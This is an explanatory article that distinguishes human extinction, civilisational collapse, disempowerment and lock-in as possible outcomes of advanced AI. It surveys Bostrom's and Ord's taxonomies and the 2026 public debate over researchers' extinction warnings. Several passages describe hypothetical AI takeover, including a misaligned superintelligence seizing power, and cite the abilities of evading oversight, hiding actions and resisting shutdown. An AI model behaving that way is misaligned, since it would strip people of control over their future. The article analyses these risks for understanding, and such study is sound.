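# Human extinction, civilisational collapse and loss of control as outcomes of advanced AI

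## What separates extinction, collapse, disempowerment and lock-in

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster may mean human extinction, civilisational collapse, disempowerment or lock-in. *Human extinction* means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. *Civilisational collapse* is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and knowledge that sustain present societies, while people survive. *Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its future, possibly with everyone still alive. *Lock-in* is a state in which nobody can change some values, rulers or institutions for a very long time. Public warnings often don't distinguish between the four, although a person can think one likely and another close to impossible.

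Most of the warnings about AI rest on two ideas. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A *superintelligence* is a system far better than people at practically every kind of mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two in a short thought experiment in *Existential Risks* (2002). The builders of the first superintelligence ask it to solve a mathematical problem and mistakenly make that its highest goal. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The machine need not hate anyone to do this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint from October, argues more generally that a system needs neither consciousness nor hostility to do great harm.

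Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but still live at the mercy of humans, who gained that position through their minds, not their muscles. Ord asked how humanity would stay in control of its future if machines surpassed people in mental ability. The *capability gap* is the difference between what AI systems and humans can do in planning, research, persuasion and other mental work.

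A capability gap alone does not determine what would happen to people. An *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them, could kill everyone, leave a few survivors after civilisation collapses, or leave billions of people well cared for but under AI rule. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose power without any seizure, as machines replace them step by step in work, government and culture. A dictator could also rule using perfectly obedient AI, without any misalignment. Many people in the field quote a *p(doom)*, an informal estimate of the probability that AI causes a disaster, often without saying which disaster they mean.

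### From global catastrophe to existential catastrophe

A *global catastrophe* is very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover. An *existential catastrophe*, such as extinction, permanently destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. An *existential risk* is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis complains in a guide to the vocabulary that writers often also use "existential risk" for the event itself, or when they mean only extinction.

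In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by scope and intensity. A risk could affect one person, a local population or all of humanity, and its harm could be endurable or terminal. His examples of endurable harms, from personal to global, were a stolen car, a national recession and the thinning of the ozone layer. A fatal car crash was terminal at the personal scale, and a genocide at the local scale. He called risks that were both global and terminal existential risks, and defined them as those whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also counted a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement as terminal, so his original concept included outcomes that people survive.

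Bostrom's classification counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. He called such events extremely horrible and added that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, still criticises him for setting the bar needlessly high and demoting mass suffering on a planetary scale to a lesser class. The chapter is wrong to treat extinction as a requirement, since Bostrom's wording also covers permanent losses that humanity survives. But its objection to the ranking is fair, because reserving the gravest label for irreversible events makes a war that kills billions sound like the smaller problem.

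Within the existential cell, Bostrom named four classes. *Bangs* are sudden extinctions. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a civilisation that technology has transformed. In a *shriek*, a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises, then slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. The runaway calculator is a bang, but Moore (2016), in a summary of the scheme, lists two AI cases among the shrieks: a badly designed superintelligence that rules over miserable people forever, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to rule everyone else in perpetuity.

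A decade later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, dropped the sound effects and introduced a yardstick. He called it technological maturity, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The four classes now read as follows:

- Human extinction: humanity ends before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. It may collapse and not recover, level off on a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
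- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, with nobody there to enjoy the wealth.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there in good order and later ruins its prospects for good.

Bostrom noted that descriptive criteria are enough to identify extinction and stagnation, while identifying flawed realisation and ruination requires a value judgement. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about a world run by machines and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

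Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, pointed out that by this yardstick even a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies counts as an existential catastrophe if it never spreads to other stars. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and longtermists are people who give the far future great weight in ethics.) Arepo thought it unhelpful to combine questions about how good the future is with questions about how long it lasts. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) suggested that in everyday use people say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction.

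In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) simplified the scheme to three outcomes, sorted by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). In the interview with Fitch, he described survivors in a ruined environment who remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. A dystopia can also arise without force. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include a world that permanently commits itself to a single fundamentalist religion, and one whose people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising what they are giving up.

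These lists have no separate category for disempowerment. A world where people live well but have no say in how it is run would have to go under Ord's dystopia or Bostrom's flawed realisation, and whether it belongs there depends on how much one values self-government.

### What humanity loses, and whether it can get it back

All of these classifications mix two questions. What does humanity lose? And can it ever get it back?

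Extinction settles both questions, because no humans are left to start again. Bostrom allowed in 2013 that another intelligent species might evolve during the billion years or so that Earth may stay habitable, but he thought this far from certain, and such a species might not have the qualities people value.

Collapse is a loss that may or may not be permanent. Bostrom wrote that even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, one might expect people to rebuild eventually. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore has to explain why recovery would fail, for instance because a resource needed for rebuilding is gone for good. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. In their view, recovery doesn't have to bring back today's states and technologies, as long as people regain enough capacity for a viable future. Arepo found that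 writers use "recovery" in different senses. Some mean the return of industry, others the return of present-day technology, and others a space programme able to settle new worlds. Two forecasters may therefore agree entirely about what will happen, even though one expects "recovery" in the weakest of these senses and the other denies it in the strongest.

Disempowerment can be reversible or permanent. People often delegate decisions but keep the means to take them back, such as holding elections, going to court, or switching suppliers. Just as a collapse is *unrecoverable* only if survivors can never regain what they lost, disempowerment is *permanent* only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

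To call a state of the world locked in is to predict that it will last, whether it is a tyranny, a religion or, in principle, a decent constitution. The four outcomes therefore don't fit on a single scale from bad to worse, because ranking them by deaths gives a different order from ranking them by recoverability. A plague that killed most of humanity but left the survivors free to rebuild would cause far more deaths than permanent machine rule over a comfortable world, but its effects would be far less permanent.

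### Survival, capacity and agency

Sienicki and Sienicki replace the single scale with three separate entries that describe the state of the world: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency.

Survival means that living humans remain. Capacity covers the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that a viable civilisation needs. Agency is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It does not require anyone to supervise every action of every machine. The preprint represents agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but only to show that higher values mean more agency. Nobody has calibrated the scale, and it does not specify how influence is spread among people.

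Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are all permanent losses, but a description of the present state cannot show that permanence. Two societies might look identical after a disaster, with the same factories gone and the same number of survivors, while only one of them could still rebuild.

Separating these outcomes also raises the standard of proof. Humans live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an argument that AI could wreck global institutions does not show that no one would survive. Similarly, evidence that people are handing decisions to machines does not show that they could never take those decisions back. The preprint helps identify which step of an argument a piece of evidence supports, but it does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

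If a dangerous AI-driven process has begun, multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment does not reliably give the chance of avoiding all three. The multiplication is valid if the three events are independent, but there is no reason to assume they are. Extinction, for example, also ends human civilisation and human agency.

Some invented numbers show the size of the mistake. Out of 100 possible futures, let 10 end in extinction, 5 in an irreversible collapse whose survivors still govern themselves, 15 in permanent disempowerment with civilisation intact, and 70 in none of these. The chance of avoiding extinction is then 90%. The chance of avoiding the permanent loss of civilisation is 85%, because the extinction futures count against it too, and for the same reason the chance of avoiding the permanent loss of agency is 75%. The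 product is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.57,

but humanity comes through in 70 futures out of 100, not 57. Multiplying has in effect counted the extinctions three times over. The error can also run the other way. If three losses exclude one another and each has a 10% chance, humanity avoids all of them 70% of the time, while the product gives about 73%. And if the three figures start from different triggering events or cover different periods, Sienicki and Sienicki warn, nobody can combine them directly at all.

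A related mistake is to begin every calculation with a disaster. The preprint splits the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without any catastrophe).

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term. An analyst who estimates only how likely a great disaster is and how likely humanity is to survive it implicitly assumes that term is zero.

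### Six futures

The table applies the three entries, together with the question of recovery, to six imagined futures.

| Future | Biological survival | Civilisational capacity | Human agency | Way back? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is dead | None | None | None | No | Human extinction; existential catastrophe |
| 99% die and the survivors rebuild | Yes | Falls steeply, then returns | Weakened, then returns | Yes | Global catastrophe with a recoverable collapse; not existential |
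| A few thousand survivors never rebuild | Yes, precariously | Gone for good | Over their own small groups only | No | Unrecoverable collapse; existential catastrophe |
| Billions live comfortably with no say | Yes | Intact, perhaps greater than today | None | Not stated | Disempowerment; existential catastrophe only if permanent and a drastic loss of potential |
| A permanent human dictatorship rules with AI enforcement | Yes | Intact | Held by the rulers alone | No | Lock-in and unrecoverable dystopia; existential catastrophe |
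| Descendants whom humans chose to become replace biological humans | No *Homo sapiens* | Intact or greater | Passes to the descendants | Perhaps not, and perhaps nobody wants one | Human extinction in the strict sense; not existential if the descendants keep what mattered |

The future in which 99% of people die is the hardest to accept as belonging to a lesser category. About 80 million of today's roughly eight billion people would remain. It would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be existential, because the survivors' descendants would regain humanity's long-term prospects. The label "existential" does not settle how bad the event would be, and that question is separate from whether extinction is worse than the other outcomes.

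Knowing that billions of people live comfortably under the machines is not enough to settle how to classify their situation. If they could vote the machines out next year, they have so far tolerated the arrangement, but if they have lost every means of removing them, they are permanently disempowered. Even then, Sienicki and Sienicki say, calling the result existential requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

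Under the dictatorship, some humans still make the decisions. Whether "humanity" has lost its influence then depends on whether a few rulers can represent the species, which the preprint's agency scale doesn't settle. Ord's scheme doesn't depend on this question, because it counts an inescapable tyranny as a dystopia whoever rules. The AI in this future may also be doing exactly what its owners want, so preventing misalignment would not be enough to prevent the dictatorship.

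The last row separates biological extinction from existential catastrophe. In 2013, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and he saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. He thought that if humans changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people of today, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and that permanently ruling out such a change might be one. Ord likewise wrote that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* presents the two passages together.

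Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons for not defining existential catastrophe as the end of the human species. First, the species will end at some point anyway, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end could count as the catastrophe. Second, a successor that was intelligent and sentient, meaning capable of experience and well-being, might preserve everything that made the loss of humans matter. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential, but they explicitly assume that humanity's prospects would disappear with the species. They say that an analyst who allows for successors has to define continuity and change the classification.

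The change could turn out badly even if people chose it. Bostrom imagined a reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for, and pointed out that people would still face a serious risk of choosing a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed. Ord's unfeeling replacement machines are an example. The row assumes that the descendants really do carry on what mattered, which anyone proposing such a change would have to show.

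### Survivors too few to reproduce

If a disaster leaves thirty people alive, all too old to have children, human extinction does not occur until the last of them dies. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction because inferring extinction from an inability to reproduce requires assumptions about biology, the technology that remains and what the survivors might do with it. A group with a working fertility clinic and stored embryos, for example, might still be able to have children.

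Yet if nothing can help the thirty, humanity has already lost its future while its last members are still alive, so the existential catastrophe comes before the extinction, perhaps by decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example with a much longer gap. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, makes escape impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everyone dies. The worst of the damage happened when the regime took hold, thousands of years before the extinction.

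The few thousand survivors in the table are also less secure than they appear there. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a human race living in stone-age conditions may or may not be more resistant to extinction than other animal species. An unrecoverable collapse can turn into extinction later, so a forecaster who counts both outcomes has to state the date at which they are counted.

### What counts as permanent

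In a second example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the totalitarian regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes an event that people should try to prevent for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes, but if it does count and humanity later breaks free, the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore stopped treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover is one catastrophe, and losing the remaining hope of escape later would be another. An escape would be a sudden large gain in expected value.

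Greaves, who works out several versions of the idea, suggests 90% as the threshold for a large fraction, and says 50% would also be reasonable. Ord deliberately left his own threshold vague and allowed that a collapse with "some remote chance of recovery" still counts.

Arepo argued for dropping the category because of this vagueness. If "unrecoverable" only means "unlikely to recover", every serious setback is unrecoverable to some degree. Ord himself wrote that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to rise again. If so, Arepo argued, most of the loss from a "permanent" dystopia comes from the early extinction it makes more likely. This objection works against anyone who uses "permanent" literally. It is weaker against lock-in, which only has to last a very long time, and the many generations living under such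 a regime would have their own reasons to care how long it lasts.

People living under such a regime might not know that it is permanent. Greaves describes a dictatorship that powerful AI has made impossible to overthrow, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and, given the evidence they have, rationally expects to win within a lifetime. Even repeated failed uprisings would not prove to them that the regime was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki ask instead for reasons why restoration would stay out of reach, and in Greaves's example only the inner circle has that evidence.

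## How "extinction-level event" is used in public debate about AI

In public debate about AI, most speakers do not distinguish between human extinction, civilisational collapse and loss of control. Many use the phrase "extinction-level event", which originally described disasters that some species survive.

In palaeontology, a mass extinction, or extinction event, is the disappearance of a large share of living species within a geologically short time. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had caused the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, about 66 million years ago. Geologists later identified the crater, Chicxulub, in Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Roughly three-quarters of species died out. An "extinction-level" impact meant one big enough to cause a similar loss.

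The film *Deep Impact* (1998) brought the phrase to a mass audience. A television reporter hears that a cabinet member resigned over "Ellie" and assumes he had an affair, but then discovers that the name is E.L.E., for extinction-level event, and refers to a comet heading for Earth. Officials in the film still expect the human species to survive, because the American government has prepared underground shelters where a million people will wait for two years and then start again.

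Writers on AI still use the asteroid imagery associated with the term "extinction-level event". In Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essayist likens a proposal for an optional slowdown in AI development to a wail from a committee room as the Chicxulub asteroid falls. But writers differ in what they mean by "extinction".

Some people mean "extinction-level event" literally. Brown (17 September 2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the AI industry thought AI could "kill the entire human species". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave roughly even odds that "we all die".

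Others mean a disaster on an enormous scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, includes a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation, though neither amounts to killing everyone. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer calls nuclear winter an extinction-level event. He then asks a chatbot how AI could cause human extinction, but describes its ideas as plausible ways to "end our civilization" rather than the species.

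People also use the phrase figuratively, for the ruin of a trade. In January 2024, after a week of heavy layoffs, Paul Farhi asked in *The Atlantic* whether American journalism was headed for an "extinction-level event". The phrase can be used in the same way of any occupation whose workers expect AI to replace them. This use rarely confuses anyone, but people much more often confuse the literal use with the "enormous disaster" use.

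### From the 2023 statement to the Coxon thread

The literal claim that AI could cause human extinction reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted the whole world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to entire societies (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

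The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, which made it easy to sign for people who otherwise disagreed. It also compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Most people picture those as killing millions or billions rather than everyone, so a reader could take "extinction" literally or as the top of a scale of very bad events.

In March 2024 an American company called Gladstone AI published an action plan on advanced AI that the US State Department had commissioned in late 2022. Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall wrote it after speaking with more than 200 people in government, research and the AI companies. They warned that in the worst case AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", either because people used it as a weapon in catastrophic attacks or because developers lost control of the systems. The document carries a disclaimer saying that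 the State Department did not adopt its conclusions. Even with the words "to the human species", "extinction-level" describes the scale of a danger and doesn't have to mean that everyone would die, so an attack with AI-designed weapons could fit the description and still leave billions alive.

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old mathematician named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest phase of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The statement is quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, and Zeteo's *The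 AI Apocalypse?* (2026) embeds the post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views within days, and millions of people learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction.

In this sentence, Coxon reports what other people believe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says in Coxon's favour that someone who worked at both companies can testify to what his colleagues think. Such a person is in a much weaker position to testify that they are right.

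One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, confirmed it in a public reply the same week. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

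Coxon made the same reservation on CNN. He told Anderson Cooper that there was no risk of extinction "right now", and that the worst today's models could do was perhaps to hack into something and damage infrastructure. In other interviews, he changed both the date and the outcome. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, and *Wired* that a "catastrophic outcome" was possible in the next few years. He may well think of these as stages of a single process, but people could lose control by the end of 2027 and still be alive, so people who saw different interviews would have come away with different predictions.

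The press then mixed the two men's statements. Hubinger's probability covered the "next decade", which runs to about 2036, while Coxon gave a deadline of 2030 but no probability. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, producing a forecast that was in neither man's post. It attributed the forecast to a single "whistleblower" and told readers there was a more than 10% chance that all humans would be dead by the next football World Cup.

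By the end of the month, Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its stock market flotation, according to Reuters and *Financial Times* reports recounted in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). This was a weaker claim than Hubinger's, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

### Who separates extinction from other disasters

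Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are the most explicit that they mean literal extinction. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and told readers, "We do not mean that as hyperbole" (quoted in Chilson, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). Soares insists that he means every single person, so a future with a million survivors in shelters would prove him wrong.

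Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, was less strict. In a reply to Coxon's thread, embedded in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the words in brackets grimly funny and asked what outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction.

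An unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition. Marks did not say which he had in mind, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the warning, because food reserves or remote refuges might help survivors of a collapse but would do nothing about a tyranny.

Benthall noticed a similar slide in Hinton's BBC appearance that week. In a discussion of whether AI would wipe people out, Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent creature around should "go ask a chicken". The comparison illustrates disempowerment rather than extinction, because there are billions of chickens but they have no say in what happens to them.

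Reporters and politicians also conflate the outcomes. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI and objected to a "handover" of society to machines, an objection that would apply even if nobody died. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* set his remarks beside Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity and Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about AI escaping human control "with potentially catastrophic results", as though all three men were describing one threat.

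Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, drew the distinction explicitly when he spoke to *Wired* the same month. He considered extinction implausible but could imagine a catastrophe. Whether he believed in "AI doom" would therefore depend on whether "doom" included catastrophes short of extinction, an ambiguity that Axios also pointed out.

### The demand for a scenario

Many critics refuse to discuss extinction until someone explains how it would happen. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the interviewer of AI safety researcher David Krueger accepts that doomsday is possible but has "yet to be shown" how it would come about. He thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want the proposed remedies, because these would give governments great new powers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks for the actual pathways to catastrophe,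 citing long experience with environmental warnings, in which new risks usually turned out to resemble old ones.

Benthall gives this complaint a structure. Analysts often break a risk down as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the hazard is the thing that does the damage, the exposure is what stands to be lost, and the vulnerability is how susceptible it is to that hazard. With extinction, the exposure is clear enough: everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later. Benthall argues that the other two terms are close to empty. "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. In the usual stories the killing is done by a disease or a nuclear war, and the people who know how dangerous those are work in other sciences. If such a disease is feasible at all, AI might only bring it forward, and anyone seriously worried should be calling for better public health institutions at least as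 loudly as for AI regulation.

Benthall concedes that this answers only part of the fear. AI might do something that people could never have done without it, or might dominate humanity on its own account, and neither would simply be an existing danger arriving sooner. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined three specific threats. According to the L.A. Times, they concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that every route needed human action and that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. That result supports the critics more than those who warn of extinction. It is fairly easy to describe a scenario in which a great many people die, but the explanation of how this would lead to nobody being left is often missing.

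In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues for taking the warnings seriously even without a complete scenario. The title means that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch. The case is a strong example of bad risk management, but it does little to answer the objection that the AI warnings lack a complete scenario, because the engineers could name the part that would fail (a rubber seal) and the condition that would make it fail (cold weather). Price acknowledges that the engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear-cut and that the link between AI experts and the danger they predict is much less direct.

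### A claim that nobody can test

Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told *Wired* that people often discuss the risk of extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her example of such a danger is the use of AI models in nuclear operations, where she fears catastrophic failures. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports her remarks in Romanian.

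Vermeer told the L.A. Times that extinction forecasts look like quantitative predictions by qualified people but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage sign makes guesswork look like mathematics. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what the guesser wants, and that the enormous spread among them suggests they contain little information about the world. Hinton offers a number himself, but agrees that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess".

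Part of the public debate is about who is qualified to estimate the risk of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* discusses Marcus's observation that most AI researchers who worry about extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. For example, someone can predict very well what a language model will do next year but have no idea how many people would survive a pandemic.

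Price answered an earlier version of this argument, which appeared in a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". He points out that risk managers almost always work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers estimated that the actual risk was nearer 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch even though neither group had data from a large statistical trial.

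Price borrows a standard for AI from aviation. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. By this standard, a critic needs to be almost certain that the warnings are wrong, not just unconvinced by them, and Price doubts that anyone, including the editors of *Nature*, has the expertise for that.

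An obvious objection to this argument is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are vast, anybody can block anything by inventing a sufficiently awful consequence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny", but the basis for those probabilities is in dispute, so he can't use them to settle the argument. His case is stronger when he asks people to look at who is raising the alarm, since the worried group includes leading scientists in the field. Their concern is a reason to investigate the risk, but not to believe any particular percentage.

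Researchers can also test parts of the claim. According to Axios, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and researchers can measure each of these abilities as it develops. Such tests could not show that loss of control would kill everyone, so the literal claim of extinction remains the least testable part of the argument.

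### The charge that extinction sells

The L.A. Times columnist offers three possible reasons for the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. The first is what he calls "doom-bragging", in which a company suggests that its product might kill everyone so that investors will think it is very powerful. The second is that it may have been prudent to mention a fear the company's chief executive had already voiced in public. The third is that the headlines may have helped draw attention away from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue. The columnist is guessing, as he more or less admits, because Anthropic did not answer his question.

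The critics disagree about what the companies gain. According to the *Nature* editorial, in passages Price quotes, the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, instead expects frightened governments to bring in rules that rich companies can meet and new competitors can't. Both could happen at different times. But if the companies benefit from both weak and strong regulation, nothing they do could count against the charge, which is the same fault critics find in the extinction forecasts.

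Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Big Technology argues that it would be a terrible one, since politicians used it to demand hearings and pauses just as both companies were preparing to sell shares. Months earlier, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compared the AI companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave oven paralyses its owners and might irradiate the human race. Big Technology adds that the whistleblowers can profit from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though this doesn't make them wrong.

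In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that people in the industry believe their warnings, but complains that they have set the terms of the debate. He says they have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and that interviewers now receive their warnings with awe and label other experts "sceptics". AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* makes a related point. It says the two popular opinions are that the danger is real and imminent or that the warnings are a ploy, and that few people consider that the warnings might be honest, mistaken, and bad for AI safety.

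### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Nature*'s editors also wanted people to stop talking about a future doomsday because AI "poses risks today". The L.A. Times lists environmental damage from data centres and job losses among the harms that extinction warnings draw attention away from. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the examples of facial recognition that limits basic freedoms and images of events that never happened. It argues, partly on practical grounds, that planning for present problems is a better use of effort because the unknowns multiply faster the further ahead people forecast. Marcus thinks the constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made the real harms worse.

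Unlike the other objections, this one includes a prediction about how people behave. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

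Hoes and Gilardi gave each participant in three treatment groups five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

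If the distraction hypothesis were right, people who had just read about existential threats should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group. The table gives the effects Hoes and Gilardi report for the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses in the study. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

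| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
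| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks, and there is little sign that they made anyone less worried about immediate ones. In the first study, they even raised concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harms. Only the lower impact rating in the second study suggests distraction. That result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger American sample. In every group in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

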